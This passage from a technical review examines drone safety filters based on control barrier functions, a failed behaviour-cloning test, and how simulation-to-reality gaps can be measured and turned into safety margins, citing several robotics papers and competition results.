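The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's commands stabilise its own system and destabilise the other, and the demonstrations aren't enough to determine which system the learner has. Sending no commands would keep both systems stable but would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of one such problem, every learned policy ended up with larger errors than a controller that did nothing.

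This theorem describes a worst case and applies to policies that take only the current state as input. The Transformer also takes earlier time steps as input, so the theorem does not prove that the Transformer had to fail.

The controller that carries out a policy's commands also affects how errors grow. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses robots whose policy sets a target position and whose inner control loop moves them towards it. The upper bound on the chance of failure depends on the prediction error multiplied by an amplification factor for the loop. For example, a policy with a loss of 0.06 and an amplification factor of 1 would have a product of 0.06, while a policy with a tenth of that loss but a factor of 20 would have a product of 0.12, and so a worse bound. In Seo's simplest model, doubling the loop's stiffness doubles the variance of the position error, and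 doubling its damping halves that variance. Seo assumes that errors are independent from step to step, so the analysis is less suitable for a policy that keeps drifting in one direction.

Covariate shift is a plausible explanation for the 200 exits, but Ma and colleagues did not rule out the simpler explanation that the recorded flights and the toy environment used different units or axes. Such a mismatch could also make every flight leave the arena, even in open space, where the scripted teacher had almost no rejected flights. The team checked for invalid numbers and mismatched array shapes, but neither check would detect a wrong unit. The demonstrations include scenes with several obstacles, while the released toy has only one, so at least some demonstrations probably came from different simulation code.

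Flying the scripted teacher through the same evaluation program tests whether the interface is at fault. If the teacher succeeds about as often as it did during data collection, the interface is probably correct. Comparing the policy's commands with the teacher's at each step of a failed flight can also help distinguish an interface error from covariate shift. A wrong unit or axis should usually cause a large difference from the first step, while covariate shift should cause a small difference that grows as the drone leaves familiar states.

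The standard remedy for covariate shift is to collect data from the states the learned policy reaches. In DAgger, a method from the early 2010s, the learned policy flies, the teacher supplies the command it would have given in each state, and the network trains again on the enlarged dataset. Labelling the states is often a lot of work for a human teacher, but a scripted one can label millions automatically. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning can work if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this kind of exploratory data, as well as policies that commit to several commands at a time.

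### A collision 141 metres from the obstacle

When Ma and colleagues first ran the 200 test flights, the program reported a collision in every one, which looked like a complete failure of the safety filter. But in the saved measurements, the hard-barrier value, h_hard = |r|² − R², was 20,042.7 at the end of one flight, so the drone was about √20,042.7, or 141 m, from the nearest obstacle.

The fault was in the environment, which used one "collision" flag both for hitting the obstacle and for leaving the arena. The team replaced the flag with four separate outcomes (success, collision, exit and timeout) and did not have to change the filter or the policy. They report that the saved measurements helped them find the faulty layer within minutes.

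All 49 tests had passed with this fault in place. A test of the termination labels would have caught it before any training.

The opposite error, labelling collisions as exits, would have been more dangerous. The program would have reported no collisions even with a broken filter, and a team might not have investigated such a welcome result. Measuring the distance to the obstacle independently guards against both errors.

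### Did zero collisions validate the filter?

The published results are much weaker evidence for the safety filter than Ma and colleagues suggest. They say the corrected result validates the filter under adversarial conditions. They argue that a competent policy would rarely approach an obstacle aggressively enough to need the filter, whereas this one flew into and through the areas around obstacles.

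Half of the episodes had no obstacle, so only 100 could have ended in a collision. If the true collision rate in those episodes were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in all 100. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is therefore about 3%.

Even this figure applies only to flights by this policy. It is little evidence of how the filter performs near an obstacle, because Ma and colleagues do not report how often the filter intervened or how close the drone came. If the filter had to act in only 10 of the 100 flights, zero collisions would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% per flight in which it acted. If it never acted, the flights did not test whether it can prevent a collision.

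Flights that leave the arena early can also make a policy look safer than it is. Naeem and Haque (2026), in *Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation via Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, tested a learned policy in a simulated arena with 50 obstacles, some of them moving. They flew 100 episodes with each version of the controller:

| Controller | Reached goal | Collided | Left arena | Timed out |
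|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, 1 decision per second | 44 | 2 | 51 | 3 |
| Policy, 10 decisions per second | 73 | 4 | 22 | 1 |
| With a goal-tracking term | 75 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| With goal tracking and barriers | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The policy alone collided only 2 to 4 times, but that count is misleading without the number of exits. Adding a goal-tracking term, which pushes the drone towards its destination, nearly eliminated exits but raised collisions to 24, because more flights went through the obstacles instead of away from them. Every flight in ParallelCBF's test ended in an exit, so the same effect could have been even stronger there.

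Intervention counts show how much evidence a result provides. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (Paudel, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports three flights in which a real quadrotor touched no obstacles. In one flight, the filter was active in 176 of 1,198 control steps. It responded to an obstacle in 4 of those steps and kept the drone away from unmapped space in the other 172. Without this breakdown, a reader might think the filter avoided obstacles far more often than it did.

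The filter may well work correctly on the toy problem, but the 200 flights are weak evidence of this because the policy always leaves the arena. Flights aimed at the obstacle, with the filter on and then off, would be a stronger test. The property-based tests are already better evidence than the 200 flights because they check the barrier in about 1,000 random configurations.

### The limit that the contract left out

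ParallelCBF's safety contract was incomplete because both of its barriers concern the obstacle and neither includes the edge of the arena, which the drone also needed to respect. A point that flies away forever keeps h_hard positive and satisfies the filter's guarantee.

On a real drone, this omission could cause a crash. An indoor drone has walls or nets around it, and if it relies on cameras in the room, it loses its position estimate when it flies out of their view. An outdoor drone may have to stay within radio range or away from people. A filter that covers only listed obstacles won't enforce any of these limits unless the designer adds them.

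The edges of a rectangular arena are easy to write as barriers. Naeem and Haque use one for each side. For an arena of width w with a safety margin m, the barriers for the left and right sides are

h_left = x − m

h_right = (w − m) − x

As with the obstacle, the barrier condition makes the point slow down as it nears an edge.

These boundary barriers would not have made ParallelCBF's policy competent. It would probably have pushed against the edge until time ran out, replacing the 200 exits with up to 200 timeouts and still failing the 85% criterion. Naeem and Haque's results do not isolate the effect of the boundary barriers, because they added the obstacle barrier at the same time, after goal tracking had already reduced the exits to 1.

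When a moving obstacle pushes the drone towards the boundary, the filter may find no command that satisfies both barriers, so the designer has to decide which limit matters more. Naeem and Haque soften the boundary barriers and keep the obstacle barrier hard. This priority makes sense when the boundary is an imaginary line, but it could be dangerous if the boundary is a concrete wall.

Paudel and colleagues' flights show that including a boundary in a safety filter doesn't guarantee that the drone will stay within it. Their second barrier is meant to keep the drone at least 35 cm from unmapped space, which could contain undetected obstacles, but its value fell below zero in all three flights. At the lowest value, −0.974, the drone was about 74 cm inside the region that the map marked as unknown, though it didn't hit anything.

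Developers can look for missing limits by comparing the ways an episode can end badly with the barriers in the filter. ParallelCBF's environment ended a flight when the point left the arena, but the filter had no barrier for that limit. Any failure without a matching barrier should be listed in the contract as an exclusion, along with the other component responsible for preventing it. This comparison is easy in a toy environment because there are few ways to fail. It cannot reveal a limit that the developer left out of both the environment and the filter.

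### Later releases

PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, lists version 0.1.0 of ParallelCBF on 1 May 2026 and version 0.1.1 on 6 May. Version 0.1.1 fixes the fault that had silenced the overfitting alarm. On the package page, Ma and colleagues say the next development cycle, 0.2, is complete and describe it as a two-dimensional archive that preserves negative results, specification mistakes and a history of amendments.

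The paper, dated 18 May, still lists version 0.2 as future work. Plans for that version include connecting the framework to Isaac Lab, a simulator that runs many robots in parallel, adding reinforcement learning, and testing the system on a real drone. Neither the paper nor the package page reports any results in three dimensions or in real flight.

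## What does a toy environment miss, and which later tests catch it?

The point in the toy environment moves at whatever velocity the filter returns, so the filter can correct an unsafe approach within a single time step. Correcting a quadrotor's approach takes longer because the quadrotor has to tilt and accelerate to reach the new velocity. A filter can therefore pass every test on the point and circle and still be unable to immediately change how fast a drone approaches an obstacle.

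### Why the command disappears

For the point, the velocity was the command u, so the barrier function h = |r|² − R² changed at the rate 2r · u. If the command sets acceleration instead, the velocity v is part of the drone's state, and

dh/dt = 2r · v

This expression does not contain u, so the filter cannot enforce dh/dt + αh ≥ 0. According to *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026), whether the condition holds then depends entirely on the system's natural dynamics. Differentiating a second time brings the command back:

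d²h/dt² = 2|v|² + 2r · u

The *relative degree* of h is the number of times we have to differentiate it before the command appears. It is one for the point and two for a drone that takes acceleration commands.

The usual repair is a *high-order* control barrier function, which Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, set out in general form. It defines a second function,

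ψ = dh/dt + α₁h

and applies the barrier condition to ψ instead of h:

dψ/dt + α₂ψ ≥ 0

Written out for the circle, this becomes

2r · u + 2|v|² + 2(α₁ + α₂) r · v + α₁α₂h ≥ 0

The condition is linear in u, so the filter is still a quadratic program. If ψ starts at zero or above, the condition keeps it there, by the same exponential argument that applied to h. Then dh/dt + α₁h ≥ 0 at every moment, so h also stays at zero or above by the same argument.

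The guarantee requires both h and ψ to be non-negative at the start. To see what this means, put the drone at r = (2, 0) with R = 1, as in the toy, and use Rahmadiansah's gains of α₁ = α₂ = 2 per second:

| Speed towards the obstacle | ψ | Required acceleration away from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 4 | None (it may speed up by 1.125 m/s²) |
| 1 m/s | 2 | 0.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 m/s | 0 | 1.875 m/s² |
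| 2 m/s | −2 | 3 m/s², but without a guarantee |

All four drones are at the same point, a metre outside the circle, but the fastest is already outside the set the filter protects. In the toy, position alone determines whether a state is safe. The table can also serve as hand-worked tests for the double integrator.

An *exponential* control barrier function is the special case where α₁ and α₂ are constants. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) points out that in this case h behaves like an overdamped second-order system, such as a door closer that shuts a door without letting it swing past the frame.

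### Thrust and torque

A controller can't freely set a real quadrotor's acceleration either. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* differentiates the barrier function h using the full equations of motion. Total thrust appears in the second derivative, but the torques that tilt the drone appear only in the fourth.

Thrust may have no effect even in the second derivative, where its contribution is proportional to the part of the thrust that points directly away from the obstacle. For a level drone next to a vertical pillar, that part is zero, and no amount of thrust changes the distance. The relative degree for thrust therefore depends on the drone's tilt. This kind of variation can make the standard repair fail. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example of a system that has no high-order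 barrier function because its relative degree is not the same everywhere.

The fourth-order filter handles the mismatch by treating the second derivative of thrust as the command and integrating it twice to get the thrust, so thrust and torque enter the same condition. According to the paper, a filter that works only with accelerations certifies only a simplified model of the drone. Such a filter may request an acceleration that tilts the drone too far or even flips it.

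With the fourth-order filter, the drone had no collisions in 300 simulated flights among 12 to 28 obstacles. It reached its goal in 261 flights and got stuck at the edge of an obstacle in the other 39, much as the point stalls in front of the circle.

*Control Barrier Function Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Dual Relative Degree* (2025) offers another solution for commands that act at different orders of differentiation. It tests a safety filter on a simulated planar quadrotor and then on a real quadrotor, where the filter ran 750 times a second. When the drone's target moved beyond a virtual fence, the filter held the drone back at the fence.

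### Conflicts, sensing and computing time

Adding more circles to the toy environment does not reveal conflicts between obstacles, because a velocity of zero satisfies the barrier condition for every stationary circle at once, so the filter always has a solution. With acceleration commands, a deceleration of (α₁ + α₂) times the velocity also satisfies every condition. At 2 m/s and with the gains above, this would take 8 m/s², so conflicts appear once the drone has an acceleration limit.

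For example, suppose a drone flies at 2.5 m/s towards the gap between two pillars. Each pillar has a radius of 1 m, including the safety margin, and their centres are 2 m ahead and 1.5 m to either side. With the same gains, each pillar's condition requires 2r · u to be at least 6.5. If the drone can accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s² along each axis, its options are:

| Manoeuvre | 2r · u for the left pillar | 2r · u for the right pillar |
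|---|---|---|
| Brake and swerve right | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Brake and swerve left | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Brake in a straight line | 6 | 6 |

The drone can satisfy either condition but not both. Yet it could fly straight through the gap with half a metre to spare on each side, so a collision can be avoidable even when the filter has no solution.

*Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) avoids conflicts between separate conditions by combining all the obstacles into one barrier function. On a real flight down a cluttered hallway, the combined function dipped slightly below zero, which the paper attributes to modelling errors and changing observations. The drone still met all the original constraints.

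When obstacles move, stopping isn't always safe, and top speed matters. Naeem and Haque show that their drone's top speed must be at least the maximum speed of the obstacle's centre plus the maximum rate at which its estimated radius can grow. In their simulations, collisions fell without the speed cap from 1 to 0 in 100 flights to a fixed target, and from 2 to 0 with a moving target. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

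The toy also gives the filter the obstacle's exact position. Naeem and Haque's filter has to estimate that position by fitting a single circle to all the nearby points its simulated laser scanner detects. If the drone were halfway between two identical obstacles, the circle would be centred on the drone. Then r = 0, so the drone's velocity has no effect on dh/dt, and h is negative even though the drone has touched nothing. A test needs more than one obstacle to reveal this problem.

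The drone's estimate of its own position can also be wrong. *UWB Meets Crazyflow* simulates eight radio beacons that measure their distance to the drone. In the better of two configurations, the measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and each beacon has a constant offset of up to 2 cm. In the worse one, these figures are 10 and 15 cm, and the drone follows a figure-eight less accurately. Simulating the sensors and the position estimator slows the simulator on a graphics processor by only about 20%, so there is little reason to leave them out of training.

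The toy's filter takes almost no time to run because, with one obstacle, its problem has a closed-form solution. Rahmadiansah's filter tests a list of candidate commands against every limit. By the formula in the paper, three obstacles give at most 29 candidates and 7 limits, or about 200 checks. With 28 obstacles, the same method would need about 17,000 checks. Rahmadiansah did not measure whether an onboard computer could run the filter fast enough.

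### The ladder of tests

Developers can add these missing features a few at a time, in a sequence of increasingly realistic tests.

| Test | What it adds | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Momentum, acceleration limits | Ignored braking distance, conflicting obstacles |
| Planar quadrotor | Tilt | Manoeuvres that need the drone to rotate too fast |
| Full 3D physics | Yaw, motor lag, aerodynamic forces | Mixed-up axes, effects of one axis on another |
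| Real firmware in the loop | The onboard controllers and their limits | Commands that the firmware clips, delays or reads differently |
| Second, independent simulator | Different physics code | Policies that rely on one simulator's quirks |
| Tethered or netted flight | The real aircraft, air and sensors | Effects that every simulator left out |

Testing a policy in a second simulator is useful because the policy can adapt to errors in the one it trained in. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, for example, reports a 97 mm intrusion into an obstacle in a second simulator.

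Nets and tethers limit the damage from a failure. A tether also pulls on the drone, which changes the dynamics the test is meant to check, while a net has little effect unless the drone comes close to it. Real flights vary in ways that a simulation with a fixed seed does not. In three netted flights with the fourth-order filter, the drone had the same straight reference path and obstacles but took a different route each time.

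A simulator can include more of the real system and still be less accurate. Schuck and colleagues compared four simulators with the same real flights of a Crazyflie around a 9-second circle. The average gap between simulated and real flight was 18 mm for their own simulator, 47 mm for gym-pybullet-drones and 88 mm for L2F. It was largest, at 104 mm, for CrazySim, the only one of the four that runs the drone's firmware. The real drone also completed a faster circle, but the simulated drone in CrazySim crashed too often on it to give a result. Running the firmware can still reveal a misread command, but it does not correct errors in the simulated physics.

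### safe-control-gym

The standard middle step is safe-control-gym. The 2021 version by Yuan and colleagues contained the cart-pole and the vertical and planar quadrotors described earlier. Each can hold a position or follow a path.

The user defines constraints as functions of the state and command whose values must not exceed zero, and the simulator reports those values at every step. It gives the controller the equations of motion in symbolic form, so a barrier-function filter and a reinforcement learning policy can run on the same task. To imitate real-world problems, the user can randomise the starting state, mass and inertia, add noise, steps or impulses to the commands and measurements, or push the drone with external forces.

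In one test, Yuan and colleagues deliberately gave the planar quadrotor a path that leaves the permitted region, so no controller could both follow it and stay within the limits. A controller that learned a correction to its model stayed within the limits, but a reinforcement learning policy with a learned safety layer, which adjusts unsafe commands, did not fully do so. A path like this prevents a drone from passing a safety test only because it never approached its limits.

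Developers need several kinds of disturbance, as other tests show. A cart-pole policy trained against an adversary that disturbed its commands was robust to random noise in them, but less robust when the pole's length differed from the one in training.

The 2021 paper reports no hardware tests. Yuan and colleagues have since added a three-dimensional quadrotor and safety filters. The latest release, version 1.0.0, dates from October 2024. The same group later built Crazyflow, which runs about 900 million simulation steps per second on a consumer graphics card.

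Other environments are built for training the safety component itself. *Safe-Aviary* (2026) extends gym-pybullet-drones to train fallback policies against simulated adversaries. The resulting filters reduced safety violations in simulation.

### The IROS 2022 competition

The best-documented transfer from simulation to hardware took place in a 2022 competition at IROS, a major robotics conference, described in *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). Teams wrote a controller to fly a Crazyflie drone through a series of gates to a target without hitting anything or leaving the arena. The controller received a gate's exact position only when the drone was within half a metre of it, which at 2 m/s leaves a quarter of a second to adjust.

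The entries went through four simulated levels. Level 0 randomised nothing, level 1 randomised the drone's mass and inertia, and level 2 also moved the gates and obstacles. Level 3 changed all of these between attempts. The organisers then flew the entries on a real Crazyflie drone. They had connected safe-control-gym to the drone's firmware, so teams' code could run on it without changes.

The organisers checked this system by writing seven controllers and flying each one 30 times. The real paths differed from the simulated ones by less than 5 cm on average, on routes from under 2 m to over 10 m long.

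The three finalists' controllers matched simulation much less closely. The best match had root-mean-square errors of 21, 19 and 7 cm along the three axes, or about 29 cm overall. Timing may explain part of this error. A drone that flies the right path at 1 m/s but 0.3 seconds late will be 30 cm from its simulated position at any given moment. The finalists were also racing, so the organisers' own controllers may have been an easier test.

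Each level awarded 20, 10 or 5 points for safety and flight time:

| Team | Levels 0 and 1 (each) | Levels 2 and 3 (each) | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| USTC | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Ekuflie | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| H² | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The easy simulations, the hard simulations and the real drone tests each had a different leading team. Ekuflie placed first in the most realistic simulations but last of the three teams on the real drone. H² won overall because it also earned the most points at every level for using little data and computing time. Without those points, Ekuflie would have won with 65, ahead of USTC with 60 and H² with 50.

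### When the simulator waits for the controller

Teetaert and colleagues attribute Ekuflie's drop to computing time. Its controller solved a demanding optimisation problem at every step. The simulator measured how long this took and issued warnings, but it paused the drone until the answer was ready, whereas a real drone keeps moving during the calculation.

According to Teetaert and colleagues, the controller fell back on a more conservative approach during the real flights. These took about 21 seconds, compared with 10 to 11.5 seconds in the team's own level 3 simulations. Ekuflie's members also thought the most likely cause was a control loop slowed by computing time and radio delays, but said this needed further investigation.

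USTC also slowed, from about 12 seconds in the harder simulations to 15.9 seconds in flight. H² took about 11 seconds in both. H²'s controller planned the route with simple polynomials and slowed the plan whenever the drone fell behind, which may have helped it cope with differences between the simulator and the real drone.

The organisers planned to enforce strict time limits in later competitions. A simulator can also reproduce the delay by continuing to apply the old command until the new one would be ready. The calculation times should be measured on the computer that will control the real drone and should include the slowest cases. This method works even in the toy environment, where a long enough delay can send the point into the circle.

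The competition provides less evidence about learned policies because none of the three finalists used reinforcement learning to fly the drone, although USTC trained a neural network to estimate the drone's mass. The drone also relied on motion capture, which most drones don't have.

### From a flat world to AirSim

*Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAVs through Optimized Simulation* (Iatsyshyn, Shakhovska and Shainoha, 2025) trained policies in a simple two-dimensional world and tested them in AirSim, a detailed 3D simulator. The simple world ran 5 million training steps in about 4 hours. AirSim had needed more than 19 hours for 270,000 steps, making it nearly 90 times slower per step.

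One policy moved the drone in steps of exactly half a metre, and another changed its velocity by 0.1 m/s at a time.

| Policy and test | Success in the 2D world | Success in AirSim (100 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | 98.3% | 95% |
| Velocity changes | Not reported | 68% |
| Velocity changes, half the obstacles moving | Not reported | 63% |

The fixed-step policy lost little or nothing in the transfer, since a gap of 3 percentage points could easily be chance in 100 flights. The velocity policy did much worse, perhaps because momentum makes the task harder or because AirSim responds differently from the simple world. We can't tell which without the policy's success rate in the simple world. A rate of 70% there would mean that the transfer did almost no harm and the policy needed better training, while 98% would mean that the simple world left out something important. Developers should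 run the same tests in both simulators whenever they move a policy to a new one.

The moving obstacles made no clear difference either, because the drop from 68% to 63% could be due to chance. Iatsyshyn and colleagues did not fly a real drone.

### When results carry over

A failure in a toy environment is most informative when the environment is easier than reality in every way that matters. Here, the simulated drone is a point that responds instantly, has perfect information and can fly at any speed. If a filter can't keep this point outside the circle, it is unlikely to protect a drone with none of these advantages. A success shows only that the filter works under these easier conditions.

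When a test is harder than reality, passing it is more informative than failing it. Suppose a simulated drone brakes less sharply, responds later and has larger sensor errors than the real one ever does. If the filter keeps the simulated drone safe under the worst combination of these conditions, that is good evidence that it will keep the real one safe. If the filter fails, the test may just have been too pessimistic.

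Most simulators are easier than reality in some ways and harder in others, so the developer has to find the cause of a failure before deciding whether it would also happen on a real drone. The crashes in CrazySim, for example, were not evidence that the controller would crash a real Crazyflie.

Research on *multi-fidelity* reinforcement learning studies how to divide training between rough simulators that need few resources and accurate ones that need more. *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025) ranks the simulators by accuracy, gives the learner a limited budget and sets how much of it each simulator uses. In *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Suryan, Gondhalekar and Tokekar (2017) found that a learner needs fewer samples in each more accurate simulator because it has already learned from the less accurate ones.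 They tested this with a real ground robot. *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Re-planning* (2024) applies the approach to quadrotors.

These methods reduce the number of expensive samples needed to learn to perform well, but they don't similarly reduce the number needed for a safety test. Thirty real flights without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of nearly 10%, no matter how many simulated flights came before them.

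Simulators also can't always be ranked from worst to best. *Adaptive Learning of Design Strategies over Non-Hierarchical Multi-Fidelity Models via Policy Alignment* (2024) addresses this problem, and CrazySim shows that it can occur with drone simulators. The 2024 paper also describes an earlier algorithm that returns to a simulator that needs less compute when it encounters something uncertain. Developers can do the same after a failed flight by reproducing the failure in the simplest test that contains its cause. For instance, reproducing a failure caused by a controller that computes too slowly requires only a double integrator with a realistic delay. That test takes seconds to run, so the team can repeat it after every software change.

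## How can the gap be measured and turned into a safety margin?

A safety filter needs a bound on its model's errors, and the bound has to come from measurements of the real drone. The basic procedure is to fly the drone, record its states and commands, run the same commands in the simulator, and compare the simulated states with the recorded ones. The hard part is choosing a bound that will also hold on later flights.

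### One step or a whole flight

To measure one-step errors, the engineer resets the model to the drone's measured state at every time step, applies the recorded command, and compares the predicted next state with the real one. The difference is the error term w. To measure the gap over a whole flight, the engineer runs the same controller in the simulator and on the drone from the same starting point, without resets, and compares the two paths.

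A model error that looks harmless after one step can become large over many. Suppose a drone brakes at 2 m/s² when the model predicts 2.5 m/s². Its position is off by only 0.1 mm after a 20 ms step, but by 25 cm after a second without correction. The problem is easier to see in the velocity error, which grows by 1 cm/s per step, so the bound has to cover velocity and tilt as well as position.

A whole-flight comparison includes this build-up, but its result applies only to the controller and task tested. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, give each run of a four-legged robot a safety score, which could be its smallest clearance from an obstacle. They find the worst expected score in simulation and subtract the largest expected difference between simulated and real scores. If these are 30 cm and 12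 cm, the expected real clearance is at least 18 cm in every test condition, although a single run can still do worse.

### Choosing a bound

Suppose an engineer records 1,000 one-step errors, of which 990 are 1 mm and 10 are 10 mm. Three common bounds give very different results:

| Bound | Value | Recorded errors above it | What it promises for similar steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 1 mm | 10 | Covers at least 95% |
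| Mean plus three standard deviations | 3.8 mm | 10 | Covers 99.9% if errors follow a normal distribution, and at least 90% if not |
| Maximum | 10 mm | 0 | Depends on the number of independent samples |

The mean plus three standard deviations is almost four times the percentile here, but it fails to cover the same ten errors. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues chose it for their Crazyflie because outliers made the maximum about two and a half times larger than this margin. Whether the smaller margin is safe depends on what caused the outliers. If the cameras briefly lost track of the drone, the model may have been right. If a motor reached its limit, the outliers are the kind of error the filter has to handle.

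### How many samples are enough?

If the samples are independent and future errors come from the same distribution, the maximum has a simple guarantee. Each sample has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile, so the chance that all N do is 0.95ᴺ. For 59 samples, this is 4.8%. The largest of 59 samples therefore exceeds the 95th percentile with just over 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution. Covering a larger share of future errors takes many more samples:

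| Share of future errors covered, with 95% confidence | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.5% | 598 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A single bad measurement can make the maximum error far too large. With 93 samples, an engineer can use the second-largest error instead and still cover 95% of errors with 95% confidence, but has to make that choice before seeing the data.

Consecutive time steps are not independent. At 25 steps a second, a drone produces 59 errors in under 2.4 seconds, and a single gust could affect all of them.

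If a bound covers 99.5% of steps and the drone takes 25 steps a second, the error exceeds the bound about once every eight seconds. This doesn't necessarily cause a violation, but the filter's guarantee no longer applies. A 15-second flight has 375 steps, so to cover every step in 95% of flights, the engineer can allow each step a 1-in-7,500 chance of exceeding the bound. Estimating that bound takes about 22,500 independent samples. Alternatively, the engineer can make 59 separate flights and use the largest error from any of them as the bound. Those flights contain about as many steps, but only the flights have to be independent, not the steps within them.

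### From a bound to a margin

Engineers should first remove the errors they can explain. *Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (2026) compares 50 simulated and 50 real flights through a 20 cm gap. In the 0.2 seconds after each crossing, the simulator underestimated the median peak rotation rate by 15% and the median peak tilt by 42%. The real drone was 20% heavier than the simulated one, and its motors responded about 14 ms late. With the correct mass and inertia and a fitted motor response in the simulator, the differences fell to 6% and 4%.

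The remaining one-step error can be added to the filter as a safety margin. If h is the distance to an obstacle and the model's prediction of h can be off by 2 mm in a 40 ms step, the error in dh/dt is up to 0.05 m/s. Tightening the barrier condition by that amount, with α = 1 per second, keeps the drone an extra 5 cm from the obstacle.

Whole-flight errors can instead determine how much to enlarge the obstacles. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* suggests enlarging them during training to absorb the 97 mm intrusion in its second simulator. If the 100 flights there were independent, a 97 mm margin would cover about 97% of similar flights with 95% confidence. It would also have covered the 8 cm intrusion on the real drone. However, retraining with larger obstacles produces a new policy, whose gap would have to be measured again.

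### Verifying a controller with the measured gap

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) use a measured gap to verify a controller in simulation. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample the gap. Send the robot to a random position, give it a random command, and compare its next state with the model's prediction.
2. Bound the gap. Take the largest difference in N samples, Λ. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, a new sample exceeds Λ with probability at most ε.
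3. Widen the model. Add a random disturbance of size up to Λ at every simulated step.
4. Verify the controller. Run it in many random scenarios in the widened model and record the worst safety score. The same formula limits the chance of a worse score in a new scenario.

They tested the method on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a shared laboratory at Georgia Tech, and on a four-legged robot, but not on a drone.

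| | Wheeled robots | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap samples | 600 | 100 |
| Share of gaps covered, with 95% confidence | 99.5% | 97% |
| Share of simulated scenarios that are safe, with 95% confidence | 99% | 99% |
| Successful hardware runs | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |

For the wheeled robots, a larger set of 2,400 samples confirmed the bound. The hardware runs alone show only that the success rates are at least 93% and 74%, with 95% confidence. Any stronger claim about the real robots depends on the widened model.

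That model can be too optimistic because its disturbances are random. If a real robot drifts 1 cm in the same direction at each of 100 steps, it ends up 1 m off course without correction. If each disturbance is instead a random point within a circle of radius 1 cm, the typical drift is only about 7 cm. A stricter test would also include disturbances that keep pushing the robot towards an obstacle.

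Choosing among several controllers can also weaken the guarantee. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot. If ten inadequate controllers each have a 5% chance of passing verification, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The team guarded against this by running the final controllers in 20,000 more simulated scenarios.

Sampling the gap is harder on a drone than on the wheeled and four-legged robots, which could hold a random command for a second or more and then stop. A drone that holds a tilt of 0.25 radians for a second travels about 1.25 m and reaches 2.5 m/s, so it needs open space and a controller that can recover it. Engineers may therefore avoid the fast, steeply tilted states where the model is least accurate.

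### A bound that depends on the state and command

A single number can describe the gap poorly. For the wheeled robots, Λ was 0.198, which combines errors in position (in metres) and heading (in radians). These robots move less than 7 mm per step, so most of the error was probably in heading, but the widened model allows the position to jump by almost 20 cm in one step.

A *simulation-gap function*, γ(x, u), gives a separate bound for each state variable, and each bound can vary with the state x and command u. A drone could then have a small margin in hover and a larger one in a fast turn. In *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024) take a grid of states and, at each point, apply every possible command to both a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. They then fit a function that is at least as large as every difference between the two sets of results.

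To cover the states between grid points, they assume that the difference changes by at most L per unit change in the state. If every state is within ε of a grid point, they can then add Lε to the fitted function. For a simulated pendulum, reducing ε from 0.011 to 0.0022 lowered the largest bound on the angular velocity error from 0.203 to 0.056. However, as with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, halving the spacing requires 4,096 times as many points.

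A larger gap also leaves a smaller safe set. The pendulum controller designed without the gap function appeared to have a larger safe set, but the pendulum left that set in the detailed simulator. With the gap function, the safe set was smaller and the pendulum stayed inside it.

The same team's *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extends the method to simulators with random effects such as sensor noise. The team repeats each combination of state and command many times and adds a margin for the uncertainty in the average. The method assumes that the outcomes have bounded variance and change gradually with the state, and that the list of commands is finite.

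The first case study uses a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. A controller based on the earlier gap function collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, with a stated guarantee of 95.95%. The second case study uses a pendulum, with a guarantee of 93.8%.

These percentages concern the *expected* next state, and the proof considers only one combination of state and command at a time, so they are not the probability of a safe run. An average can look safe when individual runs are not. For example, if half the runs pass 30 cm to the left of the planned path and half pass 30 cm to the right, the average path is exactly on the plan.

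Some of the TurtleBot figures are also inconsistent. With the printed variance bounds, the paper's formula gives a guarantee of about 57%, so at least one of the figures is probably a mistake. The bound on position error barely depends on the state or command. It is about 11 cm for a 0.01-second step, in which the robot can move at most 1 cm. No controller could counter errors that large if they all pushed the robot towards an obstacle.

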